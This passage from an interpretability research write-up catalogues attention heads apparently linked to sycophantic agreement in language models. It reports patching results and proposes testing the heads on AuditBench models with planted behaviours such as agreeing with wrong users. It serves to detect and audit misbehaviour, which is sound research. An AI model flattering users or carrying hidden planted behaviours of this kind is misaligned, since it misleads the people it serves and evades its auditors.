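| Cut-off | the threshold or rank, and results for other choices | top ten heads in layers 0 to 16 |
| Repeatability | agreement on fresh texts and under a second test | 8 of 10 heads on three other prompt formats, 4 of 10 for "Are you sure?"; needs a second test |
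| Error rates | how often the test misses real instances or labels other heads | still to measure |
| Causal evidence | the effect of intervening on the group, compared with matched-random heads | patching four heads cuts sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%; needs a random control |
| Other roles | the head's scores for other types, and how much of its effect the label explains | not induction heads; other types still to check |
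| Scope | models, versions and seeds, including those where the test failed | also found in Mistral and Gemma, over more heads; 7 of 10 present before chat training |

Error rates are the hardest field in the catalogue to fill in, because nobody has an independent list of the heads that truly perform a function. As a partial solution, researchers could train small models in which only chosen heads can perform the function, then count how often a test mislabels a head. They could also run each test on models with random weights, where any label it assigns is a mistake.

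AuditBench could show whether a good entry helps an audit. Four of its models agree with users who are wrong, and the chat-only agent identified this behaviour in 17 of 64 runs. Researchers could measure the effect of opinion heads in these four models, in the other 52, and in the original Llama 3.3 70B. If the effect is clearly larger in the four, the entry has detected a planted behaviour, and the share of other models with an equally large effect gives a false-alarm rate. Researchers would first have to find the opinion heads in a 70-billion-parameter model, since the largest model Chen and colleagues studied has 9 billion.
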